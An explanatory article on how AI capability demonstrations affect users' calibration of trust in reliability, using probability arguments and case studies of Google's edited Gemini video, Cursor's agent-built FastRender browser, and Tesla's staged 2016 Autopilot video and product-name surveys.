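# How capability demonstrations shape users' calibration of AI reliability

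## What a demonstration can and cannot show about reliability

A capability demonstration is a public showing of an AI system at work, such as a launch video, a live event or a published project. Companies use demonstrations to introduce new systems, and many people see one before they use the product. Along with test scores and product pages, demonstrations give them their first reasons to expect the system to do some things reliably and others not. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most commonly named concern about AI.

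A demonstration shows that a system succeeded, but a user needs to know how often it will succeed. An invented assistant that books train tickets illustrates how different these can be. The user types a one-line request, and the assistant succeeds only if it buys the right ticket for the right date. The main terms are defined below using this example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system can do at least once under favourable conditions | The assistant has once booked a journey with three changes correctly. |
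| Reliability | How often a system succeeds at a stated kind of task under ordinary conditions of use | The assistant gets 30 of every 100 ordinary requests right. |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of test tasks on which testers score and compare systems | A tester gives the same 200 requests to every booking assistant on the market and publishes the scores. |
| Trust | The attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose | A traveller feels confident that the assistant will get her to a job interview. |
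| Reliance | Acting on a system's output or handing it a task | She lets the assistant pay and does not check the date. |
| Calibration | The match between how often a user expects a system to be right and how often it is right | She expects 30 correct bookings in 100, and the assistant delivers 30. |
| Over-trust | Expecting more reliability than a system has | She expects 95 correct bookings in 100 and gets 30. |
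| Under-trust | Expecting less reliability than a system has | After one wrong ticket she expects 30 correct bookings from an assistant that delivers 95. |

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) similarly defines reliability as the property of consistently performing an intended function under the conditions for which the system was designed. Its definition of capabilities is somewhat wider than the one in the table because it includes how competently a system performs a task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adds an engineering requirement that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. By that standard, "the assistant is 95% reliable" is incomplete. It would also need to specify, for instance, that the figure covers domestic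 journeys requested in English and comes from a count of last month's bookings. The evidence also becomes outdated when the model or its tools change, so a filmed demonstration of one version is weak evidence about the version a customer uses six months later.

### Calibrated trust

The idea that trust should match performance comes from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring a system properly. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and frequent false alarms are a common cause.

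In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) connected these two errors to trust. They drew a graph with the automation's capability on one axis and a person's trust on the other. Trust is well calibrated on the diagonal, where it matches capability. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and may lead to misuse, while distrust lies below it and may lead to disuse. They credit the notion of calibration to Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994). As an example of overtrust, they describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they describe how some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefits.

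Lee and See also describe two finer faults in trust: poor resolution and low specificity. Resolution is how well a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If an update raises the booking assistant's reliability from 30% to 95% but a user's expectation moves only from 60% to 65%, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or situation. A user with low specificity who has watched the assistant book a domestic journey will expect it to book one across three borders just as well, because she trusts the assistant as a whole.

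They also distinguish trust from reliance. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on or the effort outweighs the benefit. Nobody can therefore infer a person's trust from her behaviour alone.

Lee and See write that before a person has used a system, trust comes from past experience in similar situations and from indirect sources such as reputation and gossip. A demonstration is one of these indirect sources. It mostly shows what the system does (performance) and much less about how it works (process), and Lee and See note that trust resting on a single basis can be volatile.

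### Selected successes and selected failures

Suppose that the assistant succeeds on 30% of ordinary requests and its maker wants a film of it booking a ticket. One attempt fails with probability 0.7. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one does not alter the odds of the next, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.7^10, which is about 2.8%. The maker therefore gets at least one good take with probability

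1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97.

Even an assistant that succeeds 5% of the time would yield a usable take in ten attempts about 40% of the time.

The usual measure of how far such a film should change a viewer's beliefs is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival. If the assistant is either 95% or 30% reliable, and the film shows a success on the only attempt anyone made, the ratio is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2 to 1 in favour of the 95% hypothesis. A viewer who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now give that hypothesis a probability of 76%.

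If the maker filmed ten attempts and showed the best, the 95% assistant would almost certainly produce at least one good take, and the 30% assistant would do so with probability 0.97. The ratio falls to 1/0.97, or about 1.03 to 1, so the same viewer should move from 50% to about 51%. The film may look identical to one made with fewer attempts, and a viewer seldom knows how many there were.

The selected film still shows that the assistant can book a ticket, which is new information if no machine has done the task before. But it doesn't show how many attempts succeeded and how many failed, which the viewer needs to know to judge reliability. If the maker had disclosed three successes in ten attempts, the viewer could have almost ruled out the 95% hypothesis. That result has a probability of less than one in ten million if the success rate is 95%, compared with about 27% if it is 30%.

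Developers do sometimes disclose how they selected their examples. When the AI company OpenAI published text samples from GPT-2, an early language model, in *Better language models and their implications* in February 2019, it said in a footnote that staff had chosen them by hand, though it believed them to be "not too unrepresentative". It also reported that a good sample took "a few tries", that the model produced reasonable text about 50% of the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and that it could do badly on technical ones. Readers could calculate from the 50% rate that three tries on a familiar topic would give at least one reasonable sample with probability 87.5%, so a page of good samples on such topics was to be expected. Besides selection, editing can also make a film differ from ordinary use, as in Google's 2023 video of its Gemini model.

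The same arithmetic applies to failures. One unselected failure is strong evidence against the assistant, because it has a probability of 0.70 if the assistant is 30% reliable and 0.05 if it is 95% reliable, a ratio of 14 to 1 in favour of the worse assistant. But suppose a critic makes a hundred bookings and posts only the worst one. Even the 95% assistant has a 99.4% chance of failing at least once in a hundred attempts, so the post hardly distinguishes the two. Pan and colleagues give a real example of why counts need a denominator. Companies that test self-driving cars in California report disengagements, the occasions on which a car leaves autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, four companies ranked in a different order by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile.

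### Repeated tasks and clean records

A film usually shows one task, whereas users string tasks together. Let the assistant now be 90% reliable, and give it a tour that needs ten separate bookings. If the bookings succeed or fail independently, it completes all ten with probability

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

Suppose an assistant books ten tickets for a tour, and each booking has an independent 90% chance of being right. About two tours in three will contain at least one wrong ticket. An assistant that is 95% reliable on each booking will complete the tour without an error about 60% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable will do so about 90% of the time.

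Researchers who test AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools) have two measures for this contrast. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k requires all k to succeed. For an assistant that succeeds 30% of the time, pass@k over ten attempts is 97% and pass^k is about six in a million. Someone who presents a selected demonstration is in effect reporting pass@k without saying how many attempts were made.

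Real agents show the gap too. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks such as web research, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran every task five times. Agents that solved a task on one run often failed it on another, even with deliberate randomness turned off wherever the model allowed it. The researchers use "reliability" more broadly than a success rate, and their overall index combines consistency across runs, tolerance of faults and rewording, and the match between an agent's stated confidence and its results. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose but the reliability index improved only slightly, and on GAIA the index barely moved.

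The 35% figure assumes that bookings fail independently, which may not be true. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently, since agents built on the same model tend to fail together. If one faulty timetable causes every wrong ticket, the bookings on a tour may all succeed or all fail, and the chance of a perfect tour rises towards 90%. Most travellers are then better off, but the few whose tours fail may have every ticket wrong.

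What about a tester who sees no failures at all? Say that a reviewer makes thirty bookings and every ticket is right. The highest failure rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the rate at which thirty clean bookings would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

If a reviewer has an assistant make 30 bookings and all of them succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still about 9.5%. An assistant that succeeds 95% of the time would pass this test about one time in five. The reviewer would need 59 bookings without a failure to bring the upper limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

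When a drug trial of n patients turns up no cases of a suspected side effect, medical researchers use the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on the side effect's rate at about 3/n. For thirty bookings, the rule gives 10%, close to the exact figure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper that recommends the rule, also tells readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm. The same question applies to demonstrations, because a reviewer who checks only that a confirmation page appeared will record a success even when the ticket is for the wrong day.

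### What a benchmark average adds

A benchmark avoids many of the problems with using a video as evidence. The tester sets the tasks before running the system, counts every failure, and publishes the number of attempts. If an assistant gets 95% of 200 requests right, and the requests are a fair sample of what users ask, the margin of error is about three percentage points, far smaller than a video of a single booking could give.

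The condition about a fair sample matters most. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that tend to be confused when only a single score is reported. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the test questions themselves, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions from which they come. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, and some pairs of models that differ significantly in benchmark accuracy do not differ significantly in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only similar questions, so a score on domestic bookings does not measure performance on cross-border bookings or on requests with misspelled station names.

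A benchmark can also be faulty. If a developer has trained a model on the test questions, a problem known as data contamination, the score will be too high. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They also found that many models remain sensitive to rewording, so a request to "end my plan" may fail where "cancel my subscription" succeeds. A test that words each task only one way cannot detect this.

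The average also doesn't show which cases will fail. Imagine two assistants that each score 90%. The first books every domestic journey correctly and gets every cross-border journey wrong, and one request in ten is cross-border. The second fails at random one time in ten on any journey. A measure from Rabanser and colleagues distinguishes them. It takes each task's success rate p over repeated runs and averages (2p − 1)^2 over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first assistant therefore scores 1 and the second 0.64. A traveller can learn to use the first assistant only for domestic journeys, but she has to check every booking the second one makes or accept that some will be wrong.

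Real benchmarks show such differences. In NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, a set of models averages about 83% on each of two tasks, one consisting of word problems about small tables of data and the other of judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each individual table problem than on each logic problem, but their performance varied more from one table problem to another. Users also can't easily guess which questions will be hard for models. On a benchmark of science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models. This is a problem for anyone who assumes that what is hard for people is hard for AI, a habit known as human projection.

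How much this matters depends on whether anyone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

### Belief and measured performance

These calculations show what a viewer should conclude from a demonstration. Finding out what viewers actually conclude requires measuring, case by case, how often they expect the system to succeed after seeing the demonstration, and comparing that expectation with the system's measured performance on the same kind of task, under the conditions in which they would use it.

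Proof that a company picked the best of ten takes shows a gap between the film and the product, but it does not show that users over-trust the product. Some may have discounted the film, and others may never have seen it. Usage figures measure reliance, and people rely on systems they distrust when they have no better option. A survey that asks people to rate their trust from one to seven measures belief more closely, but a rating of five cannot be compared with a success rate of 30%. The most direct evidence compares the success rate a user expects with the system's measured rate. If the assistant gets 30 bookings in 100 right, a viewer of the selected film who expects 95 over-trusts it by 65 percentage points. Another viewer, made sceptical by earlier launch videos, who expects 10 under-trusts it by 20.

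## Google's Gemini video and Cursor's browser

On 6 December 2023, Google introduced Gemini, a family of AI models, with a video titled "Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI". (A multimodal model takes in images and other media as well as text.) The video had 1.6 million views when the BBC published *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. In January 2026, the coding company Cursor announced that a swarm of AI agents had written a web browser in about a week. Its chief executive's post about the project drew more than 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Both companies showed real output from real systems, but in each case outsiders pointed out within two days that the demonstration left out facts a prospective user would need.

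### What viewers saw and what Gemini received

In Google's Gemini video, a person draws, moves objects and speaks, and a synthetic voice answers almost at once. Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* describes a split screen with the footage on the left and Gemini's seemingly live interpretation on the right. Gemini comments on a duck while someone is still drawing it, follows a ball under moving cups and invents a game to play on a world map.

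The Gemini video did not show a live interaction. Google confirmed to reporters that its staff had filmed the footage first, then given Gemini still frames from it and typed prompts. Gemini received no audio or video. On launch day, a creative director at Google published many of the prompts in a post for developers, *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023). The BBC and the technology news site TechCrunch compared the video with what Gemini had received.

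| Scene | What viewers saw | What Gemini received |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | A hand makes silent gestures and Gemini names the game | All three gestures together, a typed question, and the hint that it was a game |
| Cups and ball | Gemini tracks a ball under moving cups | Stills of the swaps, typed instructions, the ball's starting position and two worked examples |
| Planets | Gemini corrects the order of three drawings | A typed question that also told it to consider the distance from the sun |
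| Map game | Asked for an idea, Gemini invents "guess the country" | The rules of the game and an example turn with a wrong and a right answer |
| Rubber duck | Gemini works out the material after someone squeezes the toy | A still of the duck, then a typed statement that it squeaks |

The help made the tasks easier, as one example in Chen's post shows. When Gemini saw the three hand gestures one at a time, it described an open hand, a person knocking on a wooden door and a common symbol for the number two. It named the game only when it had all three pictures and the hint. Chen also wrote that Gemini would not always get the cup game right, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it. He gave no success rate, but viewers could not learn even this much from the video.

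Showing only the best of several takes hides how often a system fails. Google's video also showed a different task from the one Gemini had done, since Gemini appeared to respond to live speech and moving pictures but had been given still images and typed hints. The video was good evidence that Gemini could do this easier task, but even with a full count of Google's attempts, viewers could have inferred little about how reliably it would do the harder one.

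The BBC reported that the voiceover came directly from the written prompts, but TechCrunch pointed out that the spoken question about the planets left out the written prompt's hint about the sun. Oriol Vinyals, a research vice-president at Google DeepMind, later posted another exchange in which Gemini answered without that hint, although the prompt did tell it that it was an expert on planets. Chen's post includes no prompts for the scene in which Gemini comments on the unfinished drawing of a duck. Google also didn't specify which version of Gemini produced the answers. TechCrunch thought it was probably Ultra, the most capable version, which Google planned to release the following year. People who tried Google's chatbot Bard that week were using the weaker Gemini Pro.

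### Disclosure beside a demonstration and disclosure elsewhere

Google disclosed a good deal about how it made the video, but scattered the information across several places. DailyAI's *Did Google cheat with the impressive Gemini demo video?* (2023) quotes the phrase "showing it a series of images" from text in the opening seconds. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, another line at the start read "Sequences shortened throughout". Viewers had to click "more" in the description under the video to read that Google had also reduced latency, the delay before each answer, and shortened Gemini's outputs. The typed prompts, hints and worked examples were only in Chen's post, which was linked beside that statement.

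The most important facts were therefore the hardest to find. Someone who knew only that Google had cut the pauses could still believe that Gemini had responded to speech and video. Pixel Envy's author read the description and reasonably concluded that Google had sped up a real interaction. When a company lists two edits, readers tend to assume it made no larger ones, so a partial disclosure may reassure them about what it leaves out.

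Placing a disclosure beside the demonstration helps because it stays with the video when someone shares it, but viewers can still miss it. The DailyAI writer admitted to missing the opening text out of excitement and taking the video at face value. The phrase "a series of images" is also vague, since any video is a series of images, and someone who read it might not think of stills. A caption during the cup scene, stating that staff had typed the rules and supplied two solved examples, would have corrected a specific mistake when viewers were likely to make it. TechCrunch suggested a simpler fix, an opening statement that the video was a stylised representation of interactions that researchers had tested.

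### Google's defence and the advertising inquiry

Google's main defence was that the words were genuine. A spokesperson told the BBC that the video showed "real prompts and outputs from Gemini" and that Google had made it to show the range of the model's capabilities and to inspire developers. Five days after the launch, Sissie Hsiao, the vice-president in charge of Google Assistant and Bard, told a conference that "the video is completely real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Hsiao said that Google had shortened parts of the video and had stated this in it. Vinyals instead wrote that the video illustrated what experiences built with Gemini "could look like".

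These two defences are hard to reconcile, because Hsiao described the video as a record of something that had happened, while Vinyals described it as an illustration of what developers might build. The claim about the outputs seems to be true. Even TechCrunch, which called the video fake in its headline and kept the word after a spokesperson asked for a change, accepted that Gemini had produced the answers. But the critics were objecting to the inputs. Someone deciding whether to use Gemini for live help in a workshop, for example, would learn little from knowing that it had once answered a typed question about a photograph.

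The National Advertising Division (NAD) reviews US advertising for the non-profit BBB National Programs. As part of its routine monitoring, it opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed Gemini's responses to voice and video prompts, and their speed. BBB National Programs announced the outcome in September 2024, nine months after the launch, in *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024). Google agreed to unlist the standalone video, so that it would no longer appear in search results, and not to post it on other channels. The video stayed viewable beside the post that explains how Google made it.

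NAD did not rule on whether the video misled anyone. For compliance purposes, it treats the claims as though it had recommended that Google discontinue them. NAD is an industry body and cannot issue a binding order like the one the Federal Trade Commission imposed on Workado, a seller of software for detecting AI-written text.

The settlement changed where people could find the video, not its contents. Kelley Drye quotes NAD as "not concerned" that the video would mislead consumers who viewed it with the post. The video was open to question when its explanation was behind a "more" button and a link, but acceptable when both were on the same page. The correction also came late, after more than a million people had watched the video in its first days.

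### What Cursor announced

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published by Cursor engineer Wilson Lin on 14 January 2026, describes an experiment in which hundreds of agents worked on one project at the same time. Some agents planned and assigned tasks, others carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. As a test, Cursor had them build a web browser from scratch. Lin reported that they ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. He linked to the code and showed a short video of screenshots, commenting that building a browser is much harder than a simple screenshot might suggest. He did not explain how to run the browser or say whether it ran.

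Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, was more direct in a post on X: "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor." GPT-5.2 is the OpenAI model behind the agents. Truell said the code ran to more than three million lines and included a rendering engine, the part that turns a web page's code into a visible page, written from scratch. He said the engine had its own software for running JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. He added that the browser "kind of works", that it still had issues and was very far from matching the engines behind Safari and Chrome, and that simple websites appeared "quickly and largely correctly".

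Truell's post therefore contained both the stronger claim and the clearer caveat. Lin's was more restrained but left readers to infer from the screenshots that the program was usable. Coverage did not always repeat Truell's caveat. The headline of The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* continued with the phrase "a working browser", without the "kind of".

### What outsiders found in the code

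Cursor had published the code, so developers could test it themselves. The code changed from day to day, so the date of each test matters when interpreting its results.

A developer writing under the pseudonym embedding-shapes (2026) published the best-known criticism, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, on 16 January. The current version of the source code would not compile into a program that runs, and the attempt stopped with 34 errors. The project's automated checks were also failing, and each of the last 100 commits (saved versions of the code) failed too. Embedding-shapes acknowledged that Cursor had never explicitly claimed the browser worked, but argued that the wording and pictures gave that impression while Cursor provided no version known to work.

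How far does the test of 100 commits reach? It is strong evidence about what a person would have got by downloading the code at that moment. It is much weaker evidence about the week as a whole. In a later account, Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, put the peak rate at about 1,000 commits an hour. At that speed 100 commits cover

100 / 1,000 = 0.1 hours, or six minutes.

The agents may have been working more slowly at the end, in which case the window was longer. But the last hundred commits before the test were a small and unrepresentative sample of a project that had nearly 30,000 by 23 January. The test therefore could not support the suggestion that the browser had seemingly never been able to build.

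The code was compiling within hours. In a Hacker News thread under a comment by pavlov, embedding-shapes reported that a commit from 02:15 Pacific time on 16 January passed the compiler's check. Another developer had got a version to compile after about two hours of fixing errors by hand. Around the same time, Lin replied to the critics on the forum as wilsonzlin, writing that the system could occasionally leave the code incomplete and that he had merged a newer snapshot that fixed the problems.

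On 19 January the software developer Simon Willison built Cursor's browser from instructions that Cursor had just added, and got a working window. He described the results in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), a note with the same title as Lin's post. Google's home page looked mostly correct, though the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus icon floated near one of them. Willison's own site was legible, but a closing quotation mark incorrectly appeared several times. He called the results very impressive.

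Three days later, on 22 January, Lin showed Willison the browser, called FastRender, loading pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN. All three were usable but a little slow to display, according to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). JavaScript was switched off because the agents had disabled it while they were still writing the engine. Truell had listed that engine among the browser's components, and its code did exist, but anyone trying the browser that week could not have used a page that depended on JavaScript.

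The errors of 16 January also came partly from the system's design. Lin explained in the later account that when Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, the whole system slowed down because many agents tried to fix the same small fault. So Cursor accepted a low, steady rate of errors that other agents would soon repair. This is a sensible way to run an experiment, but it makes the latest version a poor choice for public release. Lin concluded that such a system needs a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot and fixes it before release.

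### "From scratch" and "without human intervention"

Critics also disputed the phrase "from scratch", because the project relied on code libraries that other people had written. It used parts of Servo, an existing browser engine, to read HTML and match style rules, and a library called Taffy for two common kinds of page layout. On Hacker News, the user pavlov repeated the charge that the browser was just a non-functional wrapper for Servo.

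That charge was too strong. Other commenters who had looked at the code replied that the agents had written much of the layout, painting and page-structure code. Willison made a similar point, arguing that a program that merely wrapped a finished engine would not have had the obvious glitches he saw. A browser developer who answered wilsonzlin agreed that the agents had done more than connect existing parts, but thought this made the result worse, calling it "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real web engine.

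Lin conceded part of the criticism. He told Willison that the agents had chosen almost all the libraries and that he had never specified how much they should write themselves. In his later account, he called that omission an oversight in the instructions and said that a subsequent run had listed the libraries the agents must not use. He also acknowledged on the forum that he had copied the JavaScript engine under development into the browser's code from a personal project.

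The claim that the agents had worked alone is harder to check. Lin told Willison that once the system had started, nobody could steer it, only stop it. Embedding-shapes noticed that the commits around the repair came from several user names, one of which suggested a person logged in to a rented server, and asked who had done the work. One commit showed signs of Cursor's own agent. The public record does not show how much a human contributed to the repair, which in any case came after the week-long run that Truell had described.

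In February the consultancy Software Improvement Group examined the code with its own commercial analysis tool. *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) reports a maintainability score of 1.3 out of 5, which puts the browser among the 5% of systems that are hardest to maintain. The firm estimated that a change would take about four times as long as in a four-star system. It has a commercial interest in finding such problems, and it did not test how well the browser displayed pages. But the score bears on whether anyone could keep the software working, which a screenshot cannot show.

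### What a viewer could check

The two demonstrations differed most in what they allowed a sceptical viewer to find out.

| Question | Gemini video | Cursor's browser |
|---|---|---|
| What did people give the system? | Visible for most scenes, in Chen's post | Known in outline, from Lin's description |
| Does the result hold up when someone else tries it? | Not testable at launch on the version that probably made the answers | Testable by anyone able to compile the code |
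| How much did people help? | The post shows hints and examples | The code alone cannot settle it |
| How often does the system succeed? | No figure | No figure |

Cursor's claims were much easier to correct because it published its code. Critics could show that the code was not ready to run, and other developers could show that it was not the empty shell the critics had described. Reporters covering Gemini depended on what Google chose to explain. They could compare the prompts with the film, but they could not run the same model to see whether it would recognise the game without a hint. Few of the people who saw Truell's post could have compiled a million lines of Rust, the programming language the agents used, so they had to rely on somebody else's account, as did most of Gemini's viewers.

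Readers' expectations of AI agents could depend a good deal on which account of Cursor's browser they read. Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, an extract from an article in The Register, cites the consultant Jason Gorman, who saw the project as proof that AI agents scale to produce broken software. Readers who knew only about the compile errors might expect too little from such agents, while those who knew only the screenshots might expect too much. Cursor engineer Jonas Nelle gave a more useful summary when he told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today" but that earlier models could not have done as well.

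Neither case includes a measurement of what viewers believed. The view counts show how far the demonstrations spread, and the articles at DailyAI and Pixel Envy show that at least two people misread Google's video. This evidence does not establish how common the misreading was, or whether anyone expected Gemini to succeed at a task more often than it did. TechCrunch's reporter became somewhat less sceptical of Google after watching the video, then later asked how anyone could trust the company's claims. If other viewers reacted the same way, the video could have caused over-trust for a day and under-trust afterwards.

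Willison's posts come closer to recording how his beliefs changed. Earlier in January he had predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI assistance by 2029. After running FastRender, he wrote that he might have been off by three years. On 27 January Willison (2026) reported on a second browser, which embedding-shapes had built with a single agent in three days and 20,000 lines of code. He had thought that such a project would need a sophisticated swarm of agents and millions of lines, and he now predicted that a small team would build a production-grade browser by 2029. Cursor's demonstration was reasonable evidence that agents could build a basic browser, but it was a poor indication of how many agents and how much code the job required. However, this is one expert's view of the pace of progress, and he did not estimate how often an agent would complete a task for a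 Cursor customer.

Google's later products came to offer live voice and video. *Building a Multimodal Study Agent with Gemini* (AI Engineer, 2026), a tutorial based on a talk by a Google DeepMind employee, describes software that accepts audio and video and can converse in real time. The 2023 film was therefore roughly right as a forecast, and Vinyals's phrase "could look like" described it fairly. A developer planning a product for two years ahead might have done well to believe the film, but someone who opened Bard in December 2023 expecting the model to watch and listen would have trusted it too much.

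## Tesla's self-driving video and product names

The evidence on Tesla's driver-assistance systems is more extensive than that on Google's Gemini video or Cursor's browser. It includes sworn testimony about how Tesla made its best-known demonstration, surveys of what drivers think the product names mean, a regulator's ruling on those names, and a jury trial over a fatal crash.

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead. Tesla sold a more ambitious package as Full Self-Driving Capability. Both require the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Engineers classify such systems as Level 2 on a scale from 0 (the human does everything) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere).

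### How Tesla made the 2016 video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X travelling on city streets and a highway, then finding a parking space. Tesla opened it with a caption stating that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", that he was doing nothing and that the car was driving itself. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that there was "no human input at all".

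Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, later described the filming under oath in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla crashed in Mountain View, California, in 2018. Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* reports his testimony that Musk had asked for a demonstration of the system's capabilities. He said the Autopilot team made a 3D map of one fixed route, from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto, which the car used to navigate. He also said that drivers took control during test runs, and that the car hit a fence in Tesla's car park when the team tried to show it parking with nobody inside.

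A lawyer asked Elluswamy whether the video showed what a production car could do at the time. "It does not," he replied. He said Tesla had meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy in 2016. Two Autopilot engineers had already told the New York Times in 2021 that the team plotted the route in advance and used mapping that buyers did not have, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video*.

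The car news site Electrek defended the film. Electrek's *Here's the real story behind Tesla's 'staged' self-driving video* points out that the footage is unedited and that the car does drive itself in it, though only after many runs and with custom software and maps. The article also cites Tesla's report to the California authorities for 2016, which lists 168 disengagements in 550 miles of autonomous test driving, all in the few weeks before the film. That is one disengagement every 3.3 miles. If they came at random at that rate, a five-mile drive would go without one with probability

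e^(−5 × 168/550) ≈ 0.22,

and ten attempts would produce at least one clean run about 91% of the time.

Electrek's defence therefore supports a claim of capability. But the caption also gave viewers a reason for the driver's presence, and that reason was wrong for the test runs, when the system needed drivers to step in. The caption was misleading about whether the car could do without a driver, which is what someone using a Level 2 system most needs to know. Elluswamy described the film as a picture of what Tesla might build, which resembles one of Google's defences of its Gemini video. If Tesla had put his description in the caption, viewers would have had much less reason to think the film showed what the car on sale could do.

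### What drivers take the names to mean

A product name reaches more people than a video, and researchers can test its effect more easily. The best-known test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers (*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019). In 2018, interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers (Teoh, *What's in a name?*, 2020). They gave each driver two of five Level 2 system names, picked at random, and asked which behaviours would be safe while the system was running, without mentioning the carmaker or explaining what the system did. About 800 people answered for each name. The table shows the survey's results for taking one's hands off the wheel, along with results for two other behaviours from IIHS's *Driving automation research program* (2022).

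| Name (carmaker) | Hands off the wheel is safe | Foot away from the pedals is safe | Adjusting the stereo is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot (Tesla) | 48% | 37% | 58% |
| ProPilot Assist (Nissan) | 33% | 30% | 55% |
| Super Cruise (Cadillac) | 27% | 37% | 54% |
| Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) | 27% | 25% | 54% |
| Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura) | 21% | 25% | 50% |

People were also more likely to approve of reading a book, texting and looking at the scenery when the system was called Autopilot. Six per cent thought a nap would be acceptable with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other names.

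Autopilot led ProPilot Assist by 15 percentage points on the question about taking hands off the wheel, with a margin of error of about five. Interviewers assigned the names at random, so chance differences between groups of drivers are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The lead on napping is less secure, at three points with a margin of about two. The cause of these gaps is less certain than the gaps themselves. By 2018 many Americans had heard of Tesla's Autopilot, and some may have been recalling news reports, Musk's promises or the 2016 film when they answered, so the survey could not separate the effect of the word from that of its reputation.

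The survey also measured judgements about safety, not expected success rates, and few respondents had driven a car with such a system. The results are better evidence of how the general public, which may include future buyers, interprets a name than of what owners believe after months of use.

Most people asked about Super Cruise made the opposite error. Knowing only the name, they underestimated what the system allowed. Cadillac designed it for hands-free driving on suitable highways, with a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead. Only 27% of those asked thought that taking their hands off the wheel would be safe.

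*Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation* examined names more generally. An online sample of drivers rated 13 terms on a scale from 1 (the human is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is), with separate ratings for steering, for speed and braking, and for monitoring. In several cases the ratings did not match the terms' technical definitions.

Tesla commissioned a survey in Germany that was disclosed in litigation over a crash in Florida. Of 675 drivers, 47 (7%) thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. This is far below the 48% in the American survey, but the questions were very different. Someone can know that a car does not drive itself and still think it safe to let go of the wheel for a while.

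*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (a US research charity), gives better evidence that the wording of a message can change beliefs. Researchers recruited 90 drivers from the Washington area who had never used a Level 2 system and trained them on a real one under an invented name, which removed any effect of Tesla's reputation. They randomly assigned each driver to training that stressed either the system's capabilities and the work it would save, or its limitations and the driver's responsibility, according to a summary from the U.S. Department of Transportation. The groups understood the same car differently and had different levels of confidence in it, and many of these differences remained after a drive on a Maryland highway. The sample was small, but the researchers controlled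 what each driver heard.

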